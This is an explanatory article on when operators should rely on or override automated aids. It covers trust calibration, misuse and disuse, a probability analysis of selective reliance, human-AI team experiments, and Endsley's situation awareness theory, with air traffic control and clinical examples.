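# Knowing when an automated aid is likely to be wrong, and when to take manual control

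## What an automated aid does and what its operator must watch

An automated aid is a system that detects, diagnoses, recommends or acts on a task for which a person stays responsible. Examples include an autopilot, software that marks suspicious shadows on chest X-rays, and a language model that drafts a clause for a lawyer who will answer for the contract. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the aid and can overrule it. No aid is right every time, so the operator must also keep judging whether to rely on it in the current conditions. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined that judgement since the 1970s, often in pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial plant operators.

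Definitions of automation differ a little. The US National Research Council, in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), defined it as a device or system that does, partly or fully, what a human operator used to do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines it as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition also covers work that nobody ever did by hand, such as comparing every pair of aircraft in a region several times a minute. Under either definition, an aid usually does only part of the job, and the operator has to coordinate the rest of the work with it.

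### Aids that inform, recommend and act

An aid that informs changes what the operator sees but leaves the decision to the operator. It may highlight two aircraft and grey out the others, calculate a time to contact from positions, headings and speeds, or attach a confidence estimate to a radar position. It can still mislead the operator, who may overlook an aircraft that the aid has wrongly greyed out.

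Aids that recommend or act take over more of the decision, and the National Research Council arranged them on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the human. The step from 5 to 6 changes the most for an operator, because from level 6 upwards the computer's choice goes ahead if the operator isn't paying attention.

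The Council thought a task's level of automation should depend on how uncertain and risky the consequences are. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results. The Council wanted less automation for instructions to pilots, whose results are less certain because a pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly.

Many aids can work at several of these levels, depending on their mode, a setting that determines which tasks the automation performs and how. Operators can lose track of the mode. The Council recounts that the crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Strasbourg had apparently confused two modes of the autoflight system, one for vertical speed and one for flight-path angle. An operator who confuses modes takes an action that would suit one mode while the aircraft is in another.

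### A controller, her aid and a storm

In an invented example, a controller is responsible for a block of airspace where aircraft cruise, climb and descend on crossing routes. Her conflict-detection aid projects each flight up to 20 minutes ahead and labels every crossing pair "conflict" or "no conflict". A conflict means that the two aircraft will pass closer than the rules allow. The label is right for 98 pairs in 100 in settled weather, but only 80 in 100 near thunderstorms. In detection mode, the aid only labels pairs. In advisory mode, it also proposes a new heading or altitude, which she can send to the pilot with one click. She can also work from the radar picture without the aid.

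Those percentages are invented, but the weakness has a real basis. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* (Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy, 2025) explains that conventional systems usually extend each flight along a single predicted path and make too little allowance for weather, navigation errors and pilots' actions. As a result, they raise false alarms and miss conflicts, and a displayed prediction becomes obsolete as soon as an aircraft leaves its path. *Use of Convective Indices to Improve the Prediction of Departure Delays* (Nunez-Portillo, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2023) describes how storms make flights deviate from their plans in position, altitude and time, while controllers face irregular traffic, more radio calls and less airspace in which to resolve conflicts. In the invented case, the aid is therefore least reliable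 during the hour when the controller has the least time to check it.

The operator has to follow the traffic and the aid at the same time. She needs to know where the aircraft are, which of them are converging, and how long she has. She also needs to know which mode the aid is in, what data it is using, and whether present conditions resemble those in which it does well. Monitoring the aid can be complicated. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), the automation chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, gives the example of a system that predicts conflicts from two kinds of radar. It may fail because of bad data from either radar or because of the algorithm that combines them, and the operator needs to be able to tell bad input from a badly set up system.

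The controller needs what is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defines it as having three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The controller sees that two aircraft are converging, understands that one is descending through the other's altitude, and expects them to be too close in six minutes. The same levels apply to the aid. She sees a storm cell across a planned route, understands that the aid is projecting the flight straight through it, and expects the aircraft's label to be wrong once the pilot turns. Automation can make situation awareness harder to maintain even when it works, because people are less aware of changes that another agent makes than of changes they make themselves. The National Research Council called the evidence for this "fairly compelling".

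At each moment she has four choices. She can accept the aid's output and act on it. She can verify it against other evidence first, perhaps by asking the pilot which way he intends to turn. She can change mode, for instance from advisory to detection, so that she keeps the alerts and works out the headings herself. Or she can take manual control and look for conflicts on the radar without the aid. Accepting does no harm unless the aid is wrong, while every other choice takes time that she could have spent on other aircraft. She can also choose differently for different parts of the sector, accepting the labels in the clear air to the south and verifying those near the storm. Much of the research, including Lee and See's, simplifies reliance by treating it as either on or off, though Lee and See note that real reliance is often more graded.

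### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trusting an aid from relying on it. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. They link the two using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. The controller trusts the aid if she expects its label to be right, and relies on it when she clears an aircraft to climb because the label reads "no conflict".

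Circumstances often prevent an operator from acting on her trust in an aid. She may trust advisory mode but leave it off because she has no time to set it up, or accept a label she doubts because eight other pairs need her attention. In both cases, someone who watched only her clicks would misjudge her trust. Self-confidence also matters, because an operator weighs the aid against her own skill at the task. A poor aid can still be the better choice for someone who would do worse by hand.

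According to Lee and See, trust in automation can rest on its performance (its record), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). These support one another, since a person who understands the process can estimate the performance. If the controller knows that the aid extends planned routes and takes no account of pilots steering around weather, she can be wary of it before its first error, whereas if she knows only its record, she has to see a number of wrong labels near storms first. Under the FAA standard, designers are to provide this kind of knowledge by making sure that users understand when the automation is likely to become unreliable.

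### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. The controller misuses the aid if she accepts its labels near the storm as readily as she does in clear air. Disuse is neglect or underuse, such as ignoring the aid on a calm day because it gave a few false alarms near the storm. Abuse is automating a function, as a designer or manager, without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

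Lee and See use the word misuse slightly differently, for the failures that result when people rely on automation inappropriately. If a controller accepts every label through a week of storms and no failure results, she has misused the aid by Parasuraman and Riley's definition but not by Lee and See's. Parasuraman and Riley's is more useful for judging a decision by what the operator could have known when she made it. By the same standard, accepting a label in settled weather is not misuse merely because the label turns out to be one of the two in 100 that are wrong.

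Operators can rely on an automated aid too much or too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground off Nantucket after a sensor problem silently disabled its satellite navigation. The crew did not check the other sources of position information that would have revealed the drift. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, took it as an established finding that people often make both errors.

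False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and a sensitive warning system can produce many. The National Research Council worked through the example of a system that catches 999 of every 1,000 hazardous events and raises a false alarm in 5.9% of safe cases. If one case in 1,000 is hazardous, a million cases contain 1,000 hazards, which set off 999 alarms, and 999,000 safe cases, which set off about 59,000. Only about one alarm in sixty is real. Pilots met this problem when ground proximity and collision warnings were first introduced in cockpits, and the Council reports that they at first tended to trust the systems less than they should have.

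Overreliance and neglect can also start from different mistakes, which need different remedies. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three. An operator may not recognise that she can choose between the automated and the manual way, may recognise the choice but misjudge how well one of them would do, or may judge correctly and knowingly take the worse one. A controller who has forgotten that she can leave advisory mode needs a reminder on the screen. One who overrates the aid near storms needs better information about its accuracy there. Neither remedy will do much for a controller who knows that she should verify and does not, and a supervisor would have to look at her workload or incentives.

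### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Most of the theory is about misjudging the aid, and Lee and See describe three ways trust can fail to match what the automation can do.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in automation matches its capability. If an aid gets 80 of 100 labels right near a storm, a controller who expects 98 overtrusts it and one who expects 50 distrusts it.

Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of the aid's capability. If the controller expects 92 correct labels out of 100 in settled weather and 90 near storms, her resolution is poor, because her trust falls by only 2 points when the aid's accuracy falls by 18. Trust can be well calibrated overall and still have poor resolution. Someone who always expects the aid's long-run average accuracy is right about the aid as a whole, but too pessimistic on calm days and too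 optimistic near storms.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the automation or a particular time. With high functional specificity, the controller trusts the labels but still checks each heading that advisory mode proposes. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when storm cells build up at three in the afternoon and recovers when they clear at five. With low temporal specificity, her trust would change only with the aid's record over the season.

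Lee and See argue that trust with all three qualities makes misuse and disuse less likely. Their model makes this a reasonable expectation, but it also implies that workload and time pressure affect reliance, so a controller whose trust is perfectly calibrated may still be too busy to check the aid. Calibration is also awkward to measure. A score on a seven-point trust questionnaire can't be compared directly with an accuracy rate, so a strict test has to ask people for a percentage.

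### Why present AI systems leave the problem in place

A textbook chapter on human-computer interaction, also titled *Automation*, groups large language models, recommender engines and partly automated cars together as forms of automation. A partly automated car can drive itself on some stretches of a route but may have to hand over to the driver on others. The lawyer with the drafted clause is in a similar position to the driver, except that nothing marks where the lawyer needs to take over.

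Operators still need judgement when an aid's average accuracy improves. Errors become rarer, which leaves the operator with fewer to learn from, and those that remain may be unevenly spread. With many physical devices, an engineer who finds that the device works at two nearby settings can assume that it works between them. The National Research Council warned in 1998 that engineers cannot assume this of software, because the functions it computes are not continuous and there are too many possible inputs to test. The Council was writing about conventional programs, but its warning seems to apply at least as well to language models. A model may give answers of quite different quality to two requests that look alike to a lawyer, so one good contract summary is weak evidence that the next will be good.

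Conditions also change after testing, sometimes within seconds. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a flight that included a simulated engine failure. On entering the mode that levels the aircraft off at a chosen altitude, its software had computed a fixed table of vertical speeds from the conditions at that moment. The automation carried on as though both engines were giving full power, the nose pitched up steeply, and the aircraft lost speed and went out of control. For the user of a language model, the change may be slower and harder to see, such as a new kind of document, a law that came into force last month, or a model that the provider has replaced without changing the interface. The controller can see the storm on her display, but the lawyer may have to find out which conditions make the aid worse before she can watch for them.

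## Why an overall accuracy figure is not enough

An aid's overall accuracy is how often an operator would be right if she accepted everything it produced. It does little to help her decide which outputs to reject. Suppose that four-fifths of the controller's aircraft pairs are in settled weather, where her aid labels 98% correctly, and the rest are near storms, where it labels 80% correctly. Its overall accuracy is 94.4%. If she gets 90% right by hand in any weather, then judging by the overall figures alone, she should accept every label. But she would get 96.4% right if she accepted the labels in settled weather and worked out the pairs near storms by hand.

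Selective reliance means accepting an aid's output in some cases and rejecting it in others, according to how likely it is to be right. It works for the controller because most of the aid's errors occur near storms. Many users have no cue as good as a nearby storm, and selective reliance can leave them worse off.

### The cost of rejecting advice at random

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, showed how this happens with a short probability calculation. They imagined an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time when working alone. The user knows that the aid makes mistakes, so they consider each piece of advice and accept only half of it. After rejecting advice, they have to solve the problem in whatever time remains, and get only 40% of those problems right. They cannot tell good advice from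 bad, so the advice they accept is right 70% of the time, like the rest. Together, the user and the aid score

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

which is worse than either of them alone. Lost time accounts for much of the damage, but not all of it. If the user were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, the pair would score 0.65, still below the aid's 0.70. Rejecting at random always produces a score somewhere between the aid's accuracy and the user's, so it can never beat the better of the two.

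Lehner and colleagues argued that nobody should assume, without a strong reason, that people accept good advice more often than bad. That would mean a user who is less accurate than the aid could pick out the aid's mistakes before working on the problem. This is a fair point, but users can sometimes do so when they know something the aid doesn't, as the controller does about the weather.

The share of advice that people accept is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and whose advice people follow 66.7% of the time. Their decisions are 100% accurate if they reject only incorrect advice, but 33.3% accurate if they reject only correct advice.

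### When selective reliance pays

The calculation needs four quantities to cover users who can discriminate:

- p is the aid's accuracy.
- h is the share of right advice that the user accepts.
- f is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts.
- u is the user's accuracy after rejecting advice.

The accuracy of the user and aid together is then

ph + u[p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The term ph covers right advice that the user accepts. The square brackets cover all the advice that the user rejects, whether right or wrong, and the user solves a share u of those problems. Wrong advice that the user accepts adds nothing to the total.

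A user who always accepts scores p. Selective reliance beats that when

u(1 − p)(1 − f) > p(1 − h)(1 − u)

The left side is the share of all problems on which the user rejects wrong advice and then finds the right answer. The right side is the share on which they reject right advice and then get the answer wrong. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

(1 − f)/(1 − h) > p(1 − u)/[u(1 − p)]

The left side is now the ratio of the user's rate of rejecting wrong advice to their rate of rejecting right advice. With p = 0.7 and u = 0.4, it has to exceed 3.5. In other words, when the user rejects advice, they have to be right more often than that advice was. In the original example, 70% of the rejected advice was right, but the user was right on only 40% of those problems.

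A moderate ability to tell right advice from wrong is not enough. If the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the ratio is 2.3 and the user and aid together score 0.66. Lehner and colleagues present this as a worthwhile improvement, and it beats the unaided user's 0.60, but the user would do better still by accepting all the advice. If the user accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, the ratio is 9 and the joint score is 0.77.

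The required ratio rises steeply as aids improve. For a user who is right 40% of the time after rejecting advice, it is 3.5 with a 70% accurate aid and 13.5 with a 90% accurate one. The ratio is much easier to reach with a weaker aid. In Lehner and colleagues' most favourable example of a discriminating user, the aid is right only 55% of the time. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the user and aid together score 0.68, higher than either alone.

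When a question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects the advice must choose the other answer, which is right whenever the advice was wrong and wrong whenever the advice was right. The required ratio is then p/(1 − p). For the controller's "conflict" and "no conflict" labels, the ratio is 4 near storms and 49 in settled weather. If she is ten times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one, overruling the aid on her own judgement raises her accuracy near storms but lowers it in settled weather.

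Users can also gain by knowing their own limits instead of the aid's. Lehner and colleagues consider a user who is right 60% of the time alone and can predict, with 70% accuracy, whether they will solve a given problem. The user works alone on the problems they expect to solve and accepts the aid's answer on the rest. Out of 100 problems, the user keeps 54 and gets 42 right. The aid is right 70% of the time, so it gets about 32 of the other 46 right. The total is 74, compared with 70 for the aid alone, and the user doesn't have to judge any of the aid's advice. The calculation assumes that the prediction takes no time.

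### Errors that the user and the aid share

So far, we have assumed that a user who rejects the aid's advice is equally likely to solve the problem whether that advice was right or wrong. This assumption is often unrealistic. Lehner and colleagues point out that a user and an aid may draw on the same knowledge, especially if the designers built the aid to imitate human experts. If so, they will tend to fail on the same problems.

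They tested an extreme case in which the user can solve only problems that the aid also gets right. With h = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the pair scores 0.67. They compared this with an earlier score of 0.68 and concluded that the effect was small, but the comparison is faulty. The 0.68 came from the example with the weaker aid, and their earlier score for these acceptance rates was 0.66. They also let the user keep the full 60% accuracy after rejecting advice in the new case, but cut it to 40% in the earlier one. If the user keeps 60% in both cases, the pair scores 0.74 when errors are independent and 0.67 when the user can solve only problems that the aid gets right.

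That difference lowers the pair's accuracy from above the aid's 0.70 to below it. Better discrimination could not raise it above 0.70, because whenever this user rejects wrong advice, they replace it with another wrong answer. The best possible score, the share of problems on which at least one of the two is right, also falls from 88% if their errors are independent to 70% if the user is right only where the aid is.

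Real overlaps between human and model errors are less extreme but still large. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and people recruited online on reading, factual knowledge, reasoning and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer of the human group was right on 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the human majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions. The actual figure was 8.9%.

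By rough arithmetic, the people were right on about 60% of the questions the model got right and 29% of those it got wrong. If they were just as accurate after rejecting the model's advice, they would have to reject its wrong answers at about 3.1 times the rate of its right ones to match its accuracy, compared with 2.2 times if their errors were independent of the model's. These people were not specialists, and experts' errors might overlap less with the model's on questions in their own field.

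Making models err differently from people may be hard. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on forecasting questions, current models did not naturally show the pattern of errors that would make it useful to combine their forecasts with people's, and that prompts designed to produce this pattern had limited effect.

### What the model leaves out

Lehner and colleagues count every answer as right or wrong and treat all mistakes as equally bad. In air traffic control, a missed conflict is far worse than a false alarm, so a controller might sensibly accept lower overall accuracy to miss fewer conflicts. The break-even condition would need to weight each type of error by how much harm it does.

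The model also includes no benefit from the aid except its advice, although a user who rejects a recommendation may still learn from the analysis behind it. Lehner and colleagues accept this but argue that the benefit comes from the information, which a designer could display without recommending anything. The fixed value of u does not show how long checking takes, which varies a good deal from task to task. The acceptance rates h and f are also fixed, although a user may discriminate well in some conditions and badly in others.

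The losses in the model come from how people use advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is consistent with this. It finds that a person who weighed the AI's information perfectly could never do worse for having it, although they would benefit less the more it overlapped with their own. In Lehner and colleagues' first example, such a person would realise that they could not tell good advice from bad, so they would accept all of it and score 0.70.

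### What experiments with AI have found

If most users are only moderately good at telling when an AI is right or wrong, people working with an AI should usually do better than people alone but worse than whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this pattern in the combined results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

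Hedges' g expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On this measure, across 370 comparisons, people working with an aid scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or aid, did better alone (95% confidence interval for the shortfall 0.07 to 0.39).

Results varied widely between experiments and depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Where the human was better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. The authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The break-even condition offers another reason, since a weaker AI makes more errors for people to correct and is easier to beat. This is only part of the explanation,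 because the combination also had to beat the stronger human. To do so, the advice people accepted had to be right more often than they would have been without it.

Two experiments by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong used the same design and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with the AI. Someone who rejected 9% of the AI's verdicts on the reviews at random would also score 69%. People could therefore have reached that score without any ability to tell when the AI was wrong, though this does not prove that they were choosing at random.

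Few experiments report enough detail to show how well people told the aid's correct answers from its wrong ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the necessary counts for seven sets of medical decisions. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The ratios below are calculated from those counts using the condition for questions with two answers.

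| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Ratio needed to beat the AI | Ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
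| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 3.5 | 7.7 |

In every task, the clinicians could to some extent tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since even the lowest ratio is above 1. On the knee scans, their final decisions corrected 203 of the AI's errors but went against 249 of its right answers. On the spinal X-rays, they corrected 55 errors and went against 25 right answers. Clinicians with AI advice did better than either clinicians or the AI alone in the three tasks where clinicians started out ahead of the AI. They did worse than the AI alone in the four where they started out behind, much as in the 2024 meta-analysis. The clinicians had settled on their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, so they did not face the loss of time that Lehner and colleagues assumed. In five of the seven tasks the AI was simulated,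 which makes the results weaker evidence about real products.

Newer evidence gives less reason for optimism than the 2024 meta-analysis, in which the shortfall seemed to be disappearing, with an average of −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and slightly above zero for those from 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, using an almost entirely new set of experiments. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 excluding experiments with unusually extreme results.

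Only 171 of those comparisons, fewer than one in ten, could be used for the second figure, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The others can show that an AI helped people, but not whether people using the AI did better than the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The new figures are therefore less reliable than the old ones, though the two analyses agree on the direction of both effects.

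Some teams divided up the work in advance, so people did not have to decide whether to accept or reject a model's advice. In an image-classification experiment from the 2024 analysis, a model estimated whether it or a person was more likely to classify each image correctly, and passed the image on if the person was. The combination scored 84%, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone. But in another experiment, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was associated with better results overall, but the experiments that used it may have differed in other ways.

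People in the experiments may also have had too little chance to learn to tell when the aid was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback in any condition. Measured against the better of the person or the AI alone, the average result for the two together was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so something else about those ten papers could account for the difference.

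## Situation awareness models applied to the aid

To tell when an aid's output is wrong, an operator has to know something about the conditions behind it. Endsley's theory of situation awareness describes how people acquire that kind of knowledge. She set it out in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), with pilots and others who control fast-changing systems in mind. The theory has since spread widely, and the publications listed by her consultancy, SA Technologies, include work on anaesthesia, power grids, infantry platoons and cars.

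Endsley treats situation awareness as what a person knows at a given moment. She separates it from the process of finding out and from the decision that follows, so a controller who knowingly accepts a doubtful label because she is busy does not lack awareness.

### The three levels, from the aid's side

In the 1980s Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, studied airline pilots who were moving to highly automated cockpits. He reported that they kept asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? These questions match Endsley's levels of perception, understanding and projection almost exactly, although the pilots were asking about the equipment rather than conditions outside the aircraft.

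The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* shows what each level would have required. When the ship's satellite receiver lost its signal, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known fix and the ship's heading and speed. Small letters on the receiver's screen showed the change. An officer who read them would have perceived the aid's mode. To understand what the mode meant, he also had to know that dead reckoning makes no allowance for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. He could then have projected that the error would grow as the ship sailed on. The error had reached about 17 miles when the ship ran aground.

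Most recorded failures occur at the first level, perception. Debra Jones and Endsley (1996) classified errors of awareness in incident reports from a US aviation safety database. About 76% were failures to perceive information correctly, 20% were failures to understand it, and fewer than 4% were failures of projection. In the largest group, about 35% of all errors, the information was available but the person did not attend to it. These figures don't show that understanding is easy, because someone who never saw the information had no chance to misunderstand it.

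Understanding depends on what Endsley calls a mental model, a person's long-term knowledge of how a system works. An operator uses it to decide which facts matter and to fill in the ones she hasn't checked. This saves time but is risky when the system is an aid. A controller who hasn't looked at the mode indicator will probably assume that the aid is in its usual mode, and she won't notice that she doesn't know. A poor mental model can also lead her to explain away contrary evidence. If she believes that the aid allows for weather, she may blame a wrong label near a storm on a slow radar update.

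Projection involves two forecasts, one of the situation and one of how well the aid will perform in it. Suppose a storm cell will reach a busy route at 3:00. The controller's aid predicts 20 minutes ahead, so some of its labels for that route become doubtful at 2:40, while the sky there is still clear. A controller who watched only the present weather would start doubting the aid 20 minutes late.

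People don't have to go through the levels in order. In a 2015 article on misconceptions about her model, Endsley stressed that they also work downwards, using what they understand to decide where to look. For example, a controller who knows that the aid ignores weather will look for storms near the routes it has cleared.

Other people can take on part of the job. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, describes how engineers in a modern control centre continuously run a second system that monitors the first, much as in the control room of a nuclear power station. The engineers are well placed to notice a failed radar feed. They are probably less likely to notice that a working conflict detector cannot handle the current weather, because the evidence for that is in the traffic.

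A lawyer who uses a language model has no such engineers and often no mode indicator. At the first level of situation awareness, the lawyer needs to know which documents the model received. At the second, the lawyer needs to know whether the task resembles those the model does well, and at the third, to anticipate where the model would fail on a longer or more unusual contract. An interface that shows only the finished clause does not help the lawyer at any of these levels.

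### How awareness sharpens trust

Kelly and colleagues point out that trust is a property of the person, while reliability is a property of the automation. Distrust is therefore correct if the system is unreliable. But reliability can change while trust stays the same, and an operator can adjust her trust only if she notices that the aid is performing worse or that conditions have become harder for it.

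Resolution is especially important for selective reliance. Lee and See credit the idea of resolution to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), who wrote about trust in decision aids. An operator's trust can have good resolution only if she sorts cases by what she knows about them.

The controller's figures show how far the sorting can go. Her aid is right on 94.4% of pairs overall and 80% near storms. Suppose that one of the pilots leaves the planned route in 30% of the pairs near storms, and that the aid is right on 95% of pairs when both pilots keep to plan but only 45% when one of them turns. These figures agree with the 80%, since

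0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80

If a controller hasn't noticed the storm, her best estimate is that the aid will be right 94.4% of the time. If she has noticed it, her best estimate is 80%. If she also knows what the pilots intend, it is 95% for some pairs of aircraft and 45% for others. All these estimates are well calibrated and differ only in resolution.

Resolution has a practical value here. If she knows only that there is a storm, she does best to work out every pair near it by hand, and scores 90%. If she knows the pilots' intentions, she can accept the labels for the pairs that keep to plan and work out the rest:

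0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.935

Her score rises by 3.5 points, and she works out fewer than a third of the pairs by hand. The calculation assumes that she is equally accurate whether or not a pilot turns, and that learning the pilots' plans takes no time. Radio calls near a storm take a lot of time, so the real gain would be smaller.

Cohen and Parasuraman later worked on displaying such information on the screen. *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) addresses the difficulty operators have in verifying aids with increasingly advanced algorithms. It proposes a method for designing "trust cues", visualisations that help an operator diagnose how trustworthy a system actually is. Experiments would be needed to show whether these cues lead operators to rely on the aid more selectively.

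### When a better aid has a less aware operator

In the controller's example, awareness improves trust. Trust also affects awareness, because people watch something less closely the more they trust it. Lee and See observe that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, which is one reason trust is useful.

Endsley's human-autonomy system oversight model, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), describes how people oversee automation. In this model, operators trust automation more as it becomes more reliable and more robust, meaning able to handle a wider range of conditions. They then give it less attention, especially when they have competing tasks, and become less aware of both the situation and what the automation is doing. As a result, they are less ready to step in when the automation meets something it can't handle.

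Endsley's automation conundrum is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. Trust is only one of the causes in her model. Passive monitoring is less engaging than doing the task, so people take in less even when they are looking. Automation with many modes and rules is harder to learn, so operators form worse mental models of it. A display that makes the automation's state obvious reduces the problem.

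The conundrum doesn't mean that a more reliable aid makes the whole system less safe. The errors that matter most are those that neither the aid avoids nor the operator catches. If the aid is right with probability r and the operator misses a share m of its errors, their frequency is

(1 − r)m

If an aid is wrong in 2% of cases and its operator misses a quarter of its errors, errors get through in 0.5% of cases. Suppose an improved version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the operator has relaxed and misses 60% of the errors. Errors now get through in 0.6% of cases, slightly more than before. Halving the aid's error rate lets more errors through only if the share the operator misses more than doubles, which can't happen if she was already missing half or more.

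Endsley's model can't show which of these applies to a particular aid, because it only links factors with arrows and has no equation for how much attention falls as reliability rises. It does help show where the chain might break. The damage occurs when attention follows the aid's overall record. A controller whose trust has good resolution can relax in settled weather, where 98% of labels are right, and still watch closely near storms. Good resolution doesn't protect her from errors that come without warning in settled weather.

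Endsley also drove a partially automated Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experience. She reported confusion about modes and unexpected interactions between them, and found that her awareness became more variable and that distraction was a particular risk. The study is weak evidence for her theory because its only driver was an expert who already held it. But it covered months of ordinary use, long enough for a driver to get used to the system, while most laboratory experiments last an hour or two.

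### Freezing the simulation

To test any of this, researchers need to measure awareness separately from performance. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The operator works in a simulator until the experimenter stops it at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions about the situation at that moment. A controller might have to mark the aircraft on an empty map, say which are descending, and name any pair that will come too close if nobody acts. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record and then restarts the exercise. The questions cover all three levels of awareness, and the operator can prepare for them only by keeping track of everything.

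In 1995, Endsley used simulated air combat to examine whether stopping the task to question pilots disrupts it, and whether blanking the screens turns the exercise into a memory test. As many as three stops in a trial had no detectable effect on the pilots' performance, and they could still answer the questions five or six minutes after a stop.

However, a skilled operator may deliberately not memorise something that she can look up in a second. Frank Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which the displays stay on and the operator answers timed questions while she works. A quick answer suggests that she knew the fact or knew where to find it. In a 2021 review of published studies, Endsley found that the two methods predicted performance about equally well, but that her own detected differences in awareness more consistently and that questions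 during the task sometimes interfered with it. A comparison by somebody who invented neither method would carry more weight.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but in another of her reviews, from 2020, such ratings diverged from the objective scores. This is to be expected, because people can't report what they have failed to notice. An officer on the *Royal Majesty*, for example, would presumably have rated his awareness of the ship's position highly even while it was off course.

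Both methods usually measure awareness of the situation, which may not include awareness of the aid. Kelly and colleagues explain that EUROCONTROL developed its own awareness measure to make sure that new systems did not distract controllers too much from the traffic. But a controller could get a perfect score by placing every aircraft correctly on the blank map, without knowing that her conflict detector had lost one of its two radars. She could then rely on the next label without realizing that it might be wrong.

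An experimenter can also add questions about the aid. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's levels to describe what an automated agent should show its operator. Their first level covers the agent's current actions and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain those predictions are. An experimenter can turn each of these into a question and check answers about mode and data sources against the simulator's record.

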